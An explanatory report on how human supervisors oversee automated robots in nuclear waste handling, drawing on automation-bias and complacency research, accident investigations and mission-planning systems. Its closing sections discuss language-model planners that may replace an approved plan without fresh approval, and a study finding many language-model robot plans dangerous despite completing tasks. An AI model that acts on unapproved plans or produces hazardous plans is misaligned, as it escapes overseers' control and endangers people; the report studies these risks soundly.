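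The test involved opening and closing 16 small valves that control the relief valves. One relief valve stayed open, and the crews had to close another valve in the same line to stop the flow. The simulator then produced a new disturbance and later an automatic reactor shutdown. Each time, the stuck valve caused trouble again, and the crews had to deal with it while handling the new problem.

Contrary to expectation, the crews' measured situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. After differences between crews were removed, the degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the remaining variation in this measure. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. They advise designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

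Wickens and colleagues welcomed a study with professionals but did not accept it as a proper test. They had several objections:

- The valve failed and the automation did not. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when people lose the help they rely on or get wrong advice from it.
- The researchers did not measure routine performance, so they could not compare a routine gain with a loss during failures.
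- The measure of situation awareness asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a real difference in performance.
- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.

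Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and still found no significant effect on response times or task performance. This weakens the objection about the number of crews. The operators' complaints could reflect unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation as well as a real loss of control.

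The objection about what failed is harder to answer. Suppose a lid jams in the container store while the robot's software is working normally. The software can show the supervisor how much force the robot has applied and which steps remain, and better software should make the supervisor's job easier. If the software itself crashes, the supervisor loses this help when it is needed. More automation could therefore plausibly make a jam easier to handle and a crash harder. The nuclear experiment is closer to the jam, and the plutonium experiment is closer to the crash.

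Real faults are often harder to separate. The stuck valve also kept the procedure system from moving to its next step, so the crews lost part of its help. Similarly, a faulty force sensor in the gripper could cause working software to stop, or to continue with a bad grip. Neither experiment shows how a supervisor would respond to software that kept running and gave wrong advice.

### Why the findings differ

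The studies probably disagree partly because they measure situation awareness differently. A supervisor in the container store knows from training that the gripping force matters, and a good display can remind them of it. To know that the force has been falling for the last ten seconds, they have to be paying attention to that lift. A supervisor could do better on a test of the first kind of knowledge while doing worse on a test of the second. The nuclear result is therefore good evidence that automated procedures did not make the crews forget what was important, but weaker evidence that the crews followed the plant's changing state.

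How people use the attention they save may matter as much. A review of driving studies, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that situation awareness was worse with automation than in manual driving when drivers were busy with something else. Adaptive cruise control manages only a car's speed, so drivers must still watch the road, while a highly automated car leaves them free to look away. A robot supervisor with no other work might use the spare attention to follow the inspection more closely, but one who is also given three more robots or paperwork will spend it on those instead.

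Lack of other work can't fully explain the nuclear result, however, because the crews had several problems to handle at once. Those problems all belonged to the same plant, so someone diagnosing a cooling fault is still thinking about pressures and valves, which helps with the stuck valve too. Unrelated work, such as answering emails, doesn't help a supervisor deal with a hanging vessel.

Evidence since the 2020 exchange has not settled the matter. Vasta and Biondi (2025) carried out a new meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because studies of partly automated cars disagreed. Some had found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of workload, while others had found that workload was about the same as in manual driving. Cars are also only a rough guide to remote handling, because a driver may have only seconds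 to respond and has usually had no special training with the automation, whereas a robot in a waste store can often stop and wait for a trained supervisor.

None of this research tests Bainbridge's argument about skill very well. The students in laboratory experiments typically learned their task within a few hours, so they had little skill to lose. The nuclear operators had plenty, but a simulator session was far too short for it to fade. Such experiments can show whether people lose track of the current situation. To find out whether they lose the ability to control a robot by hand, researchers would have to follow supervisors for months or years after a site automated its work, and compare them with colleagues who kept using manual controls.

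The evidence suggests only that, as the robot does more, supervisors at a nuclear site may recover less well when the robot's own software fails. The site can't assume that experience will protect them, because the main study with experts tested a different kind of failure. It also can't use the average from 18 experiments with mostly student participants to predict how its own staff will perform.

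### Keeping supervisors in practice

Bainbridge's simplest remedy is to have operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If each of the five supervisors in the container store opened two lids by teleoperation on every shift they worked, each would open about 25 in two months, instead of a single jammed one. The site could use empty containers, so that supervisors would keep up their skill at moving the arm without endangering a vessel.

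The alternative is to practise on a simulator. Bainbridge notes that a very simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people can learn fast and accurate reactions only on one that closely resembles the real equipment. Sellafield engineers use a virtual copy to test robot programs, which suggests that a nuclear site could build a suitable simulator. For remote handling, it would have to reproduce the camera views, the delay and any force feedback, because these cause much of the difficulty of manual control.

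No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies, using faults known to the trainer but not to the trainee. Written procedures can't cover every event either, so operators have to fill in the gaps. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to provide intelligence. A supervisor in the container store could practise finding out why a weight is wrong, where the cause is water on the vessel in one exercise and a faulty scale in another.

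Training doesn't tell a supervisor what the robot was doing a minute ago. Bainbridge favours automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, which also removes the need for a hurried takeover. The container robot can stop this way before it touches a lid or once the vessel is resting on the scale. The supervisor can then spend half an hour studying the recordings before moving anything. There may be no time for this while a vessel is in the air, so up-to-date knowledge and practised manual skills matter most during the lift.

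This practice costs money, and supervisors need more of it as the robot improves. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. If better grippers reduced jams from one lid in 500 to one in 5,000, each of the five supervisors would free a jammed lid about once in 625 nights.

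## Why do supervisors miss a robot's failures?

A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong before they can take over from a robot. In the plutonium experiment, a message announced each failure, but a gripper that is slowly losing its hold on a vessel may not trigger one. Without a message, the supervisor has to look at the right display at the right moment and understand what it shows.

Supervisors miss a robot's failures for different reasons. Their attention may fade during a long watch, or they may check the robot too rarely because it usually works. They may look at the evidence and still follow the robot's wrong advice, or they may be wrong about which mode it is in. A rest break helps a supervisor whose attention has faded, but not one who thinks the joystick is moving the camera when it is moving the gripper.

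### Watching for something rare

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in Britain in the 1940s because radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one small step each second, and pressed a key whenever it took a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half hours.

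Most of the decline came early, so a supervisor who watched the whole overnight mission would perform worse for nearly all of it. The figures probably don't apply directly here, because a double step was small and over in a second, whereas a vessel hanging crookedly from a gripper may stay visible for minutes.

Watching can be demanding, so the decline may not come simply from having too little to do. In a 40-minute simulated drive in a partly automated car, people watched for hazards that the automation might fail to handle. They detected fewer as time went on, and they did worse when watching was harder, for instance because they could not predict where a hazard would appear. They also reported high workload and stress. A display that shows the force next to the camera picture, as in Pagliara and colleagues' bolting system, could reduce this load because the supervisor does not have to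 search several screens.

Boredom is a separate problem, since a bored supervisor may stop watching altogether. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues tested this in 2013 with a four-hour simulation in which each participant supervised several uncrewed vehicles. The vehicles needed input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time.

Some participants performed well despite long distractions. The best participant was attentive for most of the session, but the second best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. This person kept returning to the task for long enough to help when needed. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. Switching attention in this way works when the software prompts the supervisor and can wait for a reply, as when it proposes the next task in the container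 store. It is much riskier when a vessel is slipping, because the supervisor gets no prompt and a delayed response may be too late.

### A robot that usually works

In the standard experiment on complacency, people had to check a machine while doing other work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, used a flight simulation on a desktop computer. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

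For one group, the routine's reliability stayed the same throughout four 30-minute sessions. For another, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes with the automation, the group with constant reliability detected about 33% of the routine's failures, compared with 82% for the other group.

Consistent reliability seems to have mattered as well as high reliability, because some participants in the constant condition had a routine with low reliability. The usual summary, that people stop checking a reliable machine, leaves this out. One plausible explanation is that people settle on how often to check and keep to it, while a machine whose reliability keeps changing makes them reconsider.

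In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the systems. They detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Across the two experiments, which had 40 participants in total, people could evidently do the task but had trouble when other work competed for their attention. For the container store, this suggests that taking paperwork away from supervisors could help more than telling them to be careful.

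The simulated routine also failed several times in a session. Supervisors in the container store would see far fewer failures, so they would have even less reason to keep checking.

It is harder to say how much checking is enough. Neville Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Researchers would have to show that the person checked less often than an ideal supervisor with the same duties. Suppose that a slipping vessel is visibly out of place for *s* seconds before it falls, and that the supervisor glances at the screen every *T* seconds. If *s* is shorter than *T*, the chance that a glance comes in time is

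*P* = *s* / *T*

If each slip is visible for ten seconds and the supervisor glances at the robot once a minute, the supervisor sees one slip in six. Glancing every 20 seconds raises this to one in two, but takes 45 glances per 15-minute container instead of 15. A supervisor who also has to look after another robot may divide their attention sensibly between the two and still miss most slips. Managers who called this complacency would be blaming the supervisor for the workload they had assigned.

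Both groups had the same duties, so this argument doesn't explain the gap between 33% and 82%. But it means the experiment can't show which group was checking at the right rate.

A machine can also become less reliable without any sign of it, which Tan and colleagues call silent reliability degradation. Operators have to infer the change from occasional, partly random errors while they work. Suppose a worn pad makes the gripper slip in one lift out of 50 instead of one in 500. The chance of a night of 40 lifts without a slip is still 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. A supervisor could watch every lift closely and see nothing unusual, even though the gripper had become ten times less reliable. Software that counted small slips over several weeks would have a better chance of finding the fault.

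### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person fails to respond to a problem because the machine gave no alert. In a *commission error*, a person follows the machine's wrong advice even though other information contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in 1999, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students flew a simulated mission in which they had to respond to changes on a set of gauges. Half of them had a computer aid that pointed out these changes and recommended what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right, so they could check every recommendation against the gauges.

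The aid failed to point out six events. Students with the aid responded correctly to only 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students without it. The aid also gave wrong advice six times, and students followed that advice about 65% of the time. In both cases, the correct information was available to them.

A site can't rely on supervisors' expertise to prevent missed failures. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. They found that training and instructions do not prevent it. They also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that complacency and automation bias both depend on how people direct their attention.

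In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right in 82% of cases when the suggestion was correct and in 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Experience clearly helped, but even the experts would have done better to ignore the wrong suggestions. Some X-rays are ambiguous, so part of the drop in accuracy may reflect a reasonable willingness to defer to a second opinion.

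In the container store, the software might label a vessel's weight as normal while the camera shows water on its surface. A complacent supervisor doesn't look at the picture, while one with automation bias may look at it and still accept the label. Showing the picture more prominently would help the first supervisor more than the second. The second might do better if they had to record their own judgement before seeing the label. That takes longer, so the site might reserve it for decisions that are hard to reverse. Adding a second supervisor to approve the label would help less than expected if both of them read the label first.

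### The wrong idea of what the machine is doing

Many machines have *modes*, and the same control or command produces different results in each. *Mode confusion* occurs when a person acts as though the machine were in a different mode from the one it is in. The Idaho drivers who fought their robot for control while it was trying to free itself had mode confusion.

In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots during an hour-long flight in a full simulator. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and altitude much more than at the indicators that showed the automation's mode, or what it was set to do. They often failed to verify the modes they had selected, or to notice when the automation changed modes by itself. Sometimes they saw the indicator but did not work out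 what it meant for the aircraft.

The last finding is the most awkward for designers, because it means a label such as "MODE 2" on a screen is not enough. A supervisor in the container store needs to know what will happen next, for example that pressing "pause" will stop the arm but keep the gripper closed. Variable autonomy makes this harder, because each change in the level of automation can also change what the controls do.

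### One lever with two functions

An uncrewed Predator B aircraft crashed near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 after its pilot accidentally cut off its fuel. The US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, described the design that made this possible in *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the aircraft's owner, US Customs and Border Protection.

The ground control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the aircraft from one, while a second operator used the other to control the camera. Both had a lever whose function depended on which console was flying the aircraft:

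| Lever position | On the flying console | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades to reduce drag | Closes the iris |

During the flight, the pilot's console froze. The pilot was allowed to move control to the camera console, but a checklist required first matching its levers to those on the frozen console. The pilot did not use the checklist. The camera lever was in its usual middle position, which became a command to cut off the fuel when the camera console took over.

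The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing altitude but did not know why. The second console's main flight display was not showing engine data. Another display listed many warnings without ranking them by urgency, and the station used the same tone for every fault. The pilot also wondered whether the second console had frozen. The engine could probably have restarted if the pilot had diagnosed the problem quickly. Instead the pilot sent the aircraft onto its automatic route for a lost radio link. It glided to the ground within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt.

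This is the clearest case of mode confusion among the accidents here, though it may have begun with the pilot forgetting to move the lever rather than misunderstanding what it did. The confusion is more certain after the transfer, when the pilot could not tell what state the engine or the console was in. Complacency and fading attention explain little, because the pilot noticed both the frozen console and the falling altitude.

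The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the absence of a flight instructor as the probable cause. This pilot was allowed to fly the aircraft only with an instructor present. The NTSB also found that a similar lever transfer had shut down the engine of a related Coast Guard aircraft in 2004, though that crew restarted it. After two such events, changing the station made more sense than relying on pilots to remember a step. Engineers proposed blocking the transfer whenever the lever positions did not match. The container store could use a similar automatic guard that withholds manual control from a supervisor while the position of their hand controller would open the gripper.

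The investigators also found that the pilots did not know what path the aircraft would first take if it lost its radio link. One pilot had entered an altitude for this route at the start of a mission but did not raise it when the aircraft flew into an area that required a higher one. If the link had failed there, the automation would have flown the route at the old altitude, which was too low.

### A test car in Tempe

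In March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes in unusual detail what the person in the driver's seat was doing.

Uber had assigned the operator to watch the road and the automation, keep hands and foot near the steering wheel and brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency. The operator had completed three weeks of training and covered this route 73 times in automated mode.

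The street lighting was sufficient, and nothing blocked the operator's view of the pedestrian during the last 5.6 seconds before impact. But the operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards a mobile phone that was playing a television programme throughout. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, one look lasted 26.5 seconds. The final look began about six seconds before impact. The operator looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start to respond.

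The operator told investigators that the tablet had needed attention just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no alert and no input at that time. Without those records, investigators might have blamed the crash on the operator having too many tasks.

The software had detected something 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the object's movement history, so it could not predict the pedestrian's path. It also could not represent a pedestrian as intending to cross anywhere except at a crossing. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for one second to allow for false alarms and give the operator a chance to act. It still did not brake after that second, because it was designed to brake only if doing so would prevent the crash completely.

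Uber had also switched off the car's original automatic braking while its own system was driving, to avoid radar interference. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The original braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so its results may be optimistic, but in track tests a standard car also stopped or slowed significantly.

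The NTSB concluded that the operator's long distraction was a typical effect of complacency. This fits the operator's 73 earlier trips and the older research the NTSB cites, which found that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. But the evidence does not show how the operator's checking changed over those trips. Watching the road carefully for 50 trips and then relaxing would fit complacency well, while watching television from the first week would better fit boredom or rule-breaking. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, so the company had little chance of noticing either pattern.

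Fading vigilance is a poor explanation because it describes people who are trying to watch. The NTSB ruled out operator tiredness and intoxication as factors. Parasuraman and colleagues' participants did well when monitoring was their only task, so the NTSB's general statement that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures is too strong.

Until five months before the crash, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to make notes. The new tablet made note-taking easier, and the company gave both jobs to one person. This saved a salary, but it gave the operator another reason to look away from the road and removed a colleague who would probably have objected to the operator watching the television programme. When testing resumed, Uber restored the second operator, kept the car's original automatic braking switched on and installed a camera system that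 alerts the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds.

### Wrong answers and blind manoeuvres

A remote assistant does not have to watch a vehicle continuously. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The car's software sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

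NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account and does not give a cause. It describes the assistant's task of answering the question, but not what the assistant could see or how long the reply took. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied. If the pictures showed them passing, a stop could have seemed unnecessary to the assistant, but this is speculation.

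Automation bias does not explain this case well, because the software had given the assistant no advice to follow. The software stopped the car correctly, then accepted the assistant's wrong answer. According to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, Waymo has told a US senator that its software can accept or reject assistants' recommendations. That ability did not help in this case. A container robot that has stopped because of a possible crack would be safer if the supervisor could keep it stopped with one click but had to mark the suspect area on the picture before letting it continue.

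Investigators also have to distinguish a remote assistant's wrong answer from a software fault. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo acknowledged that its cars had sometimes set off again before a school bus turned off its signals. All the affected cars had received new software by December 2025, a month before the incident in Austin. Most of the recorded violations came after that update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars in November 2026. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March. The number of violations that involved a remote assistant is not public. The trade publication School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies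 use such assistants.

Tesla lets remote staff drive its robotaxis directly. In July 2025, a safety monitor asked for help because the automated system would not move the car. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another operator hit a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour after a monitor asked for help with navigation. Electrek (2026) found these descriptions in Tesla's reports to the regulator. By October there were five such crashes, including one with a parked car at 0.4 miles per hour and one with a rubbish container at about 1 mile per hour.

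The two crashes with a safety monitor are better evidence about teleoperation than about missed failures. Someone had already noticed that the automation needed help, and the operators then had to steer through a tight space from a distance, which people often do badly even when they are paying full attention.

The 1997 collision between an uncrewed Progress cargo ship and the Russian space station Mir was similar. The station's commander was testing a system for steering the ship by hand from inside Mir. The commander had a television picture from the ship's camera but no radar reading of distance or speed. In the picture, the station was hard to distinguish from the clouds behind it. Crewmates looked for the ship through the windows. The ship came in too fast, hit one of the station's modules and punctured its hull, and the crew had to seal the module off.

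The crew lacked the information they needed to judge the approach. Complacency and automation bias are not plausible explanations, because the commander was concentrating hard and controlling every movement. A site that returned to teleoperation to keep its supervisors attentive could therefore have fewer accidents caused by inattention but more caused by missing information.

### Five pipes at Fukushima Daiichi

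In August 2024, TEPCO was preparing to take the first small sample of melted fuel from reactor Unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi. Five pipes would push a telescopic device into the containment vessel, and workers had to connect them in numerical order. On 22 August, a final check on site showed that the order was 2, 3, 4, 1, 5, and the team stopped before the device had passed the isolation valve.

TEPCO's *Causes and Countermeasures for Suspension of Unit 2 PCV Fuel Debris Trial* (2024) traces the error to the last days of July:

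1. Contractor workers were supposed to carry all five pipes to the device. They carried four and left pipe 1 behind, because their radiation doses were nearing the limit planned for the day.
2. In their hurry to leave, they assumed that all the pipes were in place and reported this to the work manager. The manager accepted the report without visiting the area, where radiation was high.
3. The next day, workers threaded a cable through the four pipes. They assumed that pipe 1 was already in the device.
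4. The manager then noticed that one pipe was missing and found it, but assumed it was pipe 2 and did not check its number.
5. Pipes 2, 3 and 4 had the same design, so the manager reasoned that the supposed pipe 2 could go in just before pipe 5. This would save the workers from rearranging the others and so reduce their exposure to radiation.
6. TEPCO confirmed that the cable was in the pipes but did not check their order.

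The manager's reasoning in the fifth step was sound, but the pipe was the wrong one. Pipe 1 had a different specification but looked the same from outside. The pipes had numbers on them, but workers in full-face masks and protective suits could not always read them, and operators in the remote control room could not see them at all.

Workers had practised threading the cable in a full-size copy of the site, but the pipes there were already in the right order, so they did not practise reading the numbers. TEPCO regarded carrying and unpacking the pipes as general preparation, and neither trained workers for these tasks nor planned to check the work.

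Several people relied on a colleague's earlier report instead of checking the pipes themselves, which would have exposed someone to more radiation. This resembles complacency or automation bias, but it was not strictly either, because no one involved was supervising automation when the error arose. TEPCO named the lack of a checking process as the main cause, which seems fair, since a more attentive operator in the control room could not have read the numbers.

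The team could not correct the order of the pipes that day because there was not enough time within the workers' radiation limit, according to an Associated Press report in The Independent. TEPCO then added clearer markings, rearranged the pipes and changed its procedures so that its own staff would be present. According to METI, Japan's industry ministry, the minister also urged the company to manage preparatory work properly. TEPCO's *Commencement of the Unit 2 fuel debris trial retrieval* (2024) records that the device passed through the isolation valve on 10 September.

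The work soon stopped again when the cameras on the device stopped working properly, possibly because of the high radiation. The American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* reports that the company replaced them and operators restarted the work on 28 October. The operators could easily notice this failure because they lost the pictures they needed, whereas the wrong order of the pipes had gone undiscovered for more than three weeks.

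The container store could have the same kind of hidden error. If someone swaps containers 14 and 15 when loading them, the robot may open, weigh and close both correctly but compare each with the wrong record. A supervisor watching the arm would see nothing wrong. Having the robot read a number on each container before touching the lid would be a better safeguard than more careful watching, provided the camera can read the number.

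### What accident reports leave out

When a supervisor notices a failing grip and lowers the vessel in time, usually nobody investigates. Accident reports therefore contain a lot of detail about how supervision fails but very little about how often it succeeds. UA.News points out that Tesla does not disclose how often its remote operators intervene. Without that figure, it is hard to judge a crash count, because five crashes in 50 interventions would be alarming but five in 50,000 might not be.

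According to the Uber investigation, the company's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they occasionally met pedestrians crossing the road away from a marked crossing. Some operators presumably braked in time, but without a count of those cases, nobody can calculate how reliable the operators were. It is also unknown how common it was for operators to watch a phone without having an accident. If many did so, the operator in the fatal crash was partly unlucky, and the company had a much larger problem than one employee's behaviour.

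Investigators also have to decide how far back to look for causes. Besides the pilot's role, the official findings on the Predator B crash mention repeated console failures and poor maintenance. The Aviation Safety Network, which reproduces the official brief, says staff had swapped processor cards between the two consoles before the flight instead of replacing a faulty one. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues applied a standard classification of human error to the same accident and found many underlying errors that the NTSB had not addressed. The list of causes can therefore depend on the method, and any mechanism assigned to an accident is partly an interpretation.

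Most of these cases involve vehicles, which often can't stop and wait for a supervisor as a robot arm can. But a crash is obvious immediately, whereas an arm can damage a seal or jam a bolt slightly out of line without anyone noticing until the container leaks months later. By then it may be impossible to tell which lift caused the damage or who was watching, so accident records probably undercount the failures that supervisors of robot arms miss.

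## What changes when the robot carries out a whole mission without intervention?

If a supervisor is likely to miss a slipping vessel anyway, the people running a site may ask whether anyone needs to watch. In mission-based automation, the supervisor has to put everything they know about lids, vessels and bad grips into the mission before it starts. This includes deciding what the robot should do about any lid that might jam, whereas under supervised autonomy the supervisor can decide what to do about a particular lid when it jams.

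### Writing the mission down

If a lid won't turn, a person following a list of steps will stop and ask, but a robot working alone needs an instruction for that case. A complete mission therefore specifies the order of the tasks, the condition for starting each one, the regions the robot may not enter, the points where it needs permission, and what it should do if a task goes wrong.

A task ends when the robot completes it, finds that it can't, or stops because it is about to exceed a limit. The last two should be distinguished because they call for different responses. If a lid won't turn, the problem is probably with that container, so the robot can put it back and take the next. If an arm drifts towards a forbidden region, a sensor may be faulty, which would affect every later container.

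For one container in the store, the mission might look like this:

| Task | Start only if | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take the container from the rack | Its number matches the list | Leave it in the rack |
| 2. Open the lid | There is no visible dent, or the supervisor gives permission | Tighten the lid and return the container |
| 3. Lift the vessel onto the scale | The scale reads zero and sensors confirm the grip | Lower the vessel, close the lid and return the container |
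| 4. Weigh the vessel | The vessel is at rest on the scale | Set the vessel and its container aside |
| 5. Test it for leaks | The weight is within 50 grams of the record | Set the vessel and its container aside |
| 6. Pack it back into the container | Sensors confirm the grip | Leave the vessel on the scale and end the mission |
| 7. Close the lid | The vessel sits at the right depth | Leave the container on the bench and end the mission |
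| 8. Return the container | The lid is tight and the rack space is free | Leave the container on the bench and end the mission |

If a starting condition for a task does not hold, the robot treats that task as failed. If any of tasks 1 to 5 fails, it moves on to the next container. Throughout the mission, it may not exceed the approved gripping force, raise a vessel more than 30 centimetres above the bench or reach over the neighbouring racks. If it is about to do any of these, it puts down whatever it is holding at the nearest approved place and ends the mission.

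The robot reads the empty scale before it lifts the vessel, because if it found a fault afterwards, it would be holding the vessel with nowhere to put it. Each task also needs a time limit, so that a leak test that never gives a result doesn't keep the robot waiting until morning. The robot also needs a fallback for unanswered permission requests. If the camera shows a dent at 3 a.m. and nobody responds, the robot puts the container back and carries on with the others.

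A limit protects a vessel only if the robot can measure it. A person can follow the rule "do not open wet containers", but a robot can't if its camera software doesn't recognise water. Planning software can compare a mission with a list of the tasks the robot can perform and the limits it can detect, and reject the mission if it requires anything that isn't on the list. The supervisor should also approve the instructions that the robot will run. If another program translates the plan into robot commands after the approval, a translation error can change the mission without anyone noticing.

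A mission should be simple enough for the supervisor to rehearse every possible course of events. If each failure and each limit led straight to a fixed ending, there would be 17 routes through the eight tasks: one in which everything works, and two for each task, ending in either a failure or a limit. If the robot instead went on to the next task whatever happened, there would be 3⁸ = 6,561 possible sequences. A supervisor could rehearse 17 routes in an afternoon. The real number of routes would be somewhat higher than 17, because lowering a vessel or returning a container can also fail.

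The supervisor does not have to rehearse all 40 containers separately if the robot starts each one in the same state, with an empty gripper and a clear bench. But the shelf for vessels that the robot sets aside fills up during the night, so the mission needs an instruction for what to do when it is full. That instruction is easy to forget when planning one container at a time.

### From watching to checking

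Operators can also rehearse a mission in simulation. *Tactical Mobile Robot Mission Specification and Execution* describes MissionLab, a system that Arkin, Collins and Endo developed for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The operator draws a mission as a diagram, and software turns the diagram into a program for a particular robot. The operator then runs the mission in a simulator, faster than real time, before loading it onto the robot.

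During the mission, the operator can watch the robot's progress on a console and pause it, advance it one step at a time or abort the mission. A robot that carries its own computer can run the same program without a radio link. A site with such a robot could therefore run the same mission with and without a supervisor at the console, and compare the number of dropped vessels.

A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so rovers there can't be controlled live. For 28 years, human drivers have planned each route as a series of waypoints, sent it and seen the result later. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by generative AI, which NASA describes as a first on another planet. The AI used pictures from orbit and data on the slope of the ground. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than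 500,000 variables before sending them.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes the work left to people. Engineers first gave the company's model, Claude, data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude laid out the route in ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work. The engineers reviewed the result and made only minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side, so they divided the route more finely there.

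The engineers could improve the plan at that point because they had information the planner lacked. Rechecking the same orbital pictures would probably have helped less. In the container store, the person who approves the night's mission should likewise look at something the planning software did not use, such as fresh pictures of the racks.

The engineers estimate that planning with Claude will take half as long. The estimate is plausible, but it comes from two drives by a team that was trying out the method, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. A bad plan can have severe consequences. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out. Perseverance can steer itself around obstacles between waypoints, so the plan did not have to anticipate every rock.

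People also have work to do after a mission. The container robot's supervisor reads the log in the morning, too late to prevent a drop during the mission, but can compare 40 lifts and may find gradual wear that no single lift would reveal.

### When a language model writes the plan

Engineers are building similar planners for marine robots, often to let operators describe missions in ordinary language. *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one for inspecting ships' hulls. In simulation, a language model turned instructions into structured plans, but the software for carrying out those plans was still in development. In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (2026), a model first checks whether an underwater vehicle can carry out the mission, then writes a plan, and writes a new one if the vehicle behaves unexpectedly.

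Replanning makes it harder to tell what the supervisor has approved. If the supervisor approves a plan in the evening and the model replaces it during the night, nobody has approved what the robot does next. A cautious site could limit the model to responses the supervisor has already approved, such as returning a container or setting it aside.

*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes a mission for a group of drones, and nothing runs until the operator confirms it. The operator sees a short summary and can also read the model's reasoning and the code that the drones will execute. If the operator rejects the plan, perhaps because of a gust of wind that it doesn't account for, the correction becomes a constraint on the next plan. An operator in a hurry may well read only the summary,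 and so could miss a dangerous step that appears only in the code.

A robot's plan can complete the task and still be dangerous. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested 23 language models on robot planning tasks. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife with a child nearby. Both leaving it on the table and shutting it in a drawer complete the task, but only the drawer keeps it away from the child. The researchers did not tell the models which actions were dangerous. A program checked whether each plan reached the goal and whether it triggered a danger.

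On a set of 1,044 hard tasks, the best planner failed to produce a workable plan in only 0.4% of cases, but its plans were dangerous in more than 28%. For the safest model, nearly one in five workable plans were dangerous. These models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but planning ability and safety did not improve together. Among 18 open-source models of very different sizes, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share of plans that avoided danger stayed between 38% and 57%.

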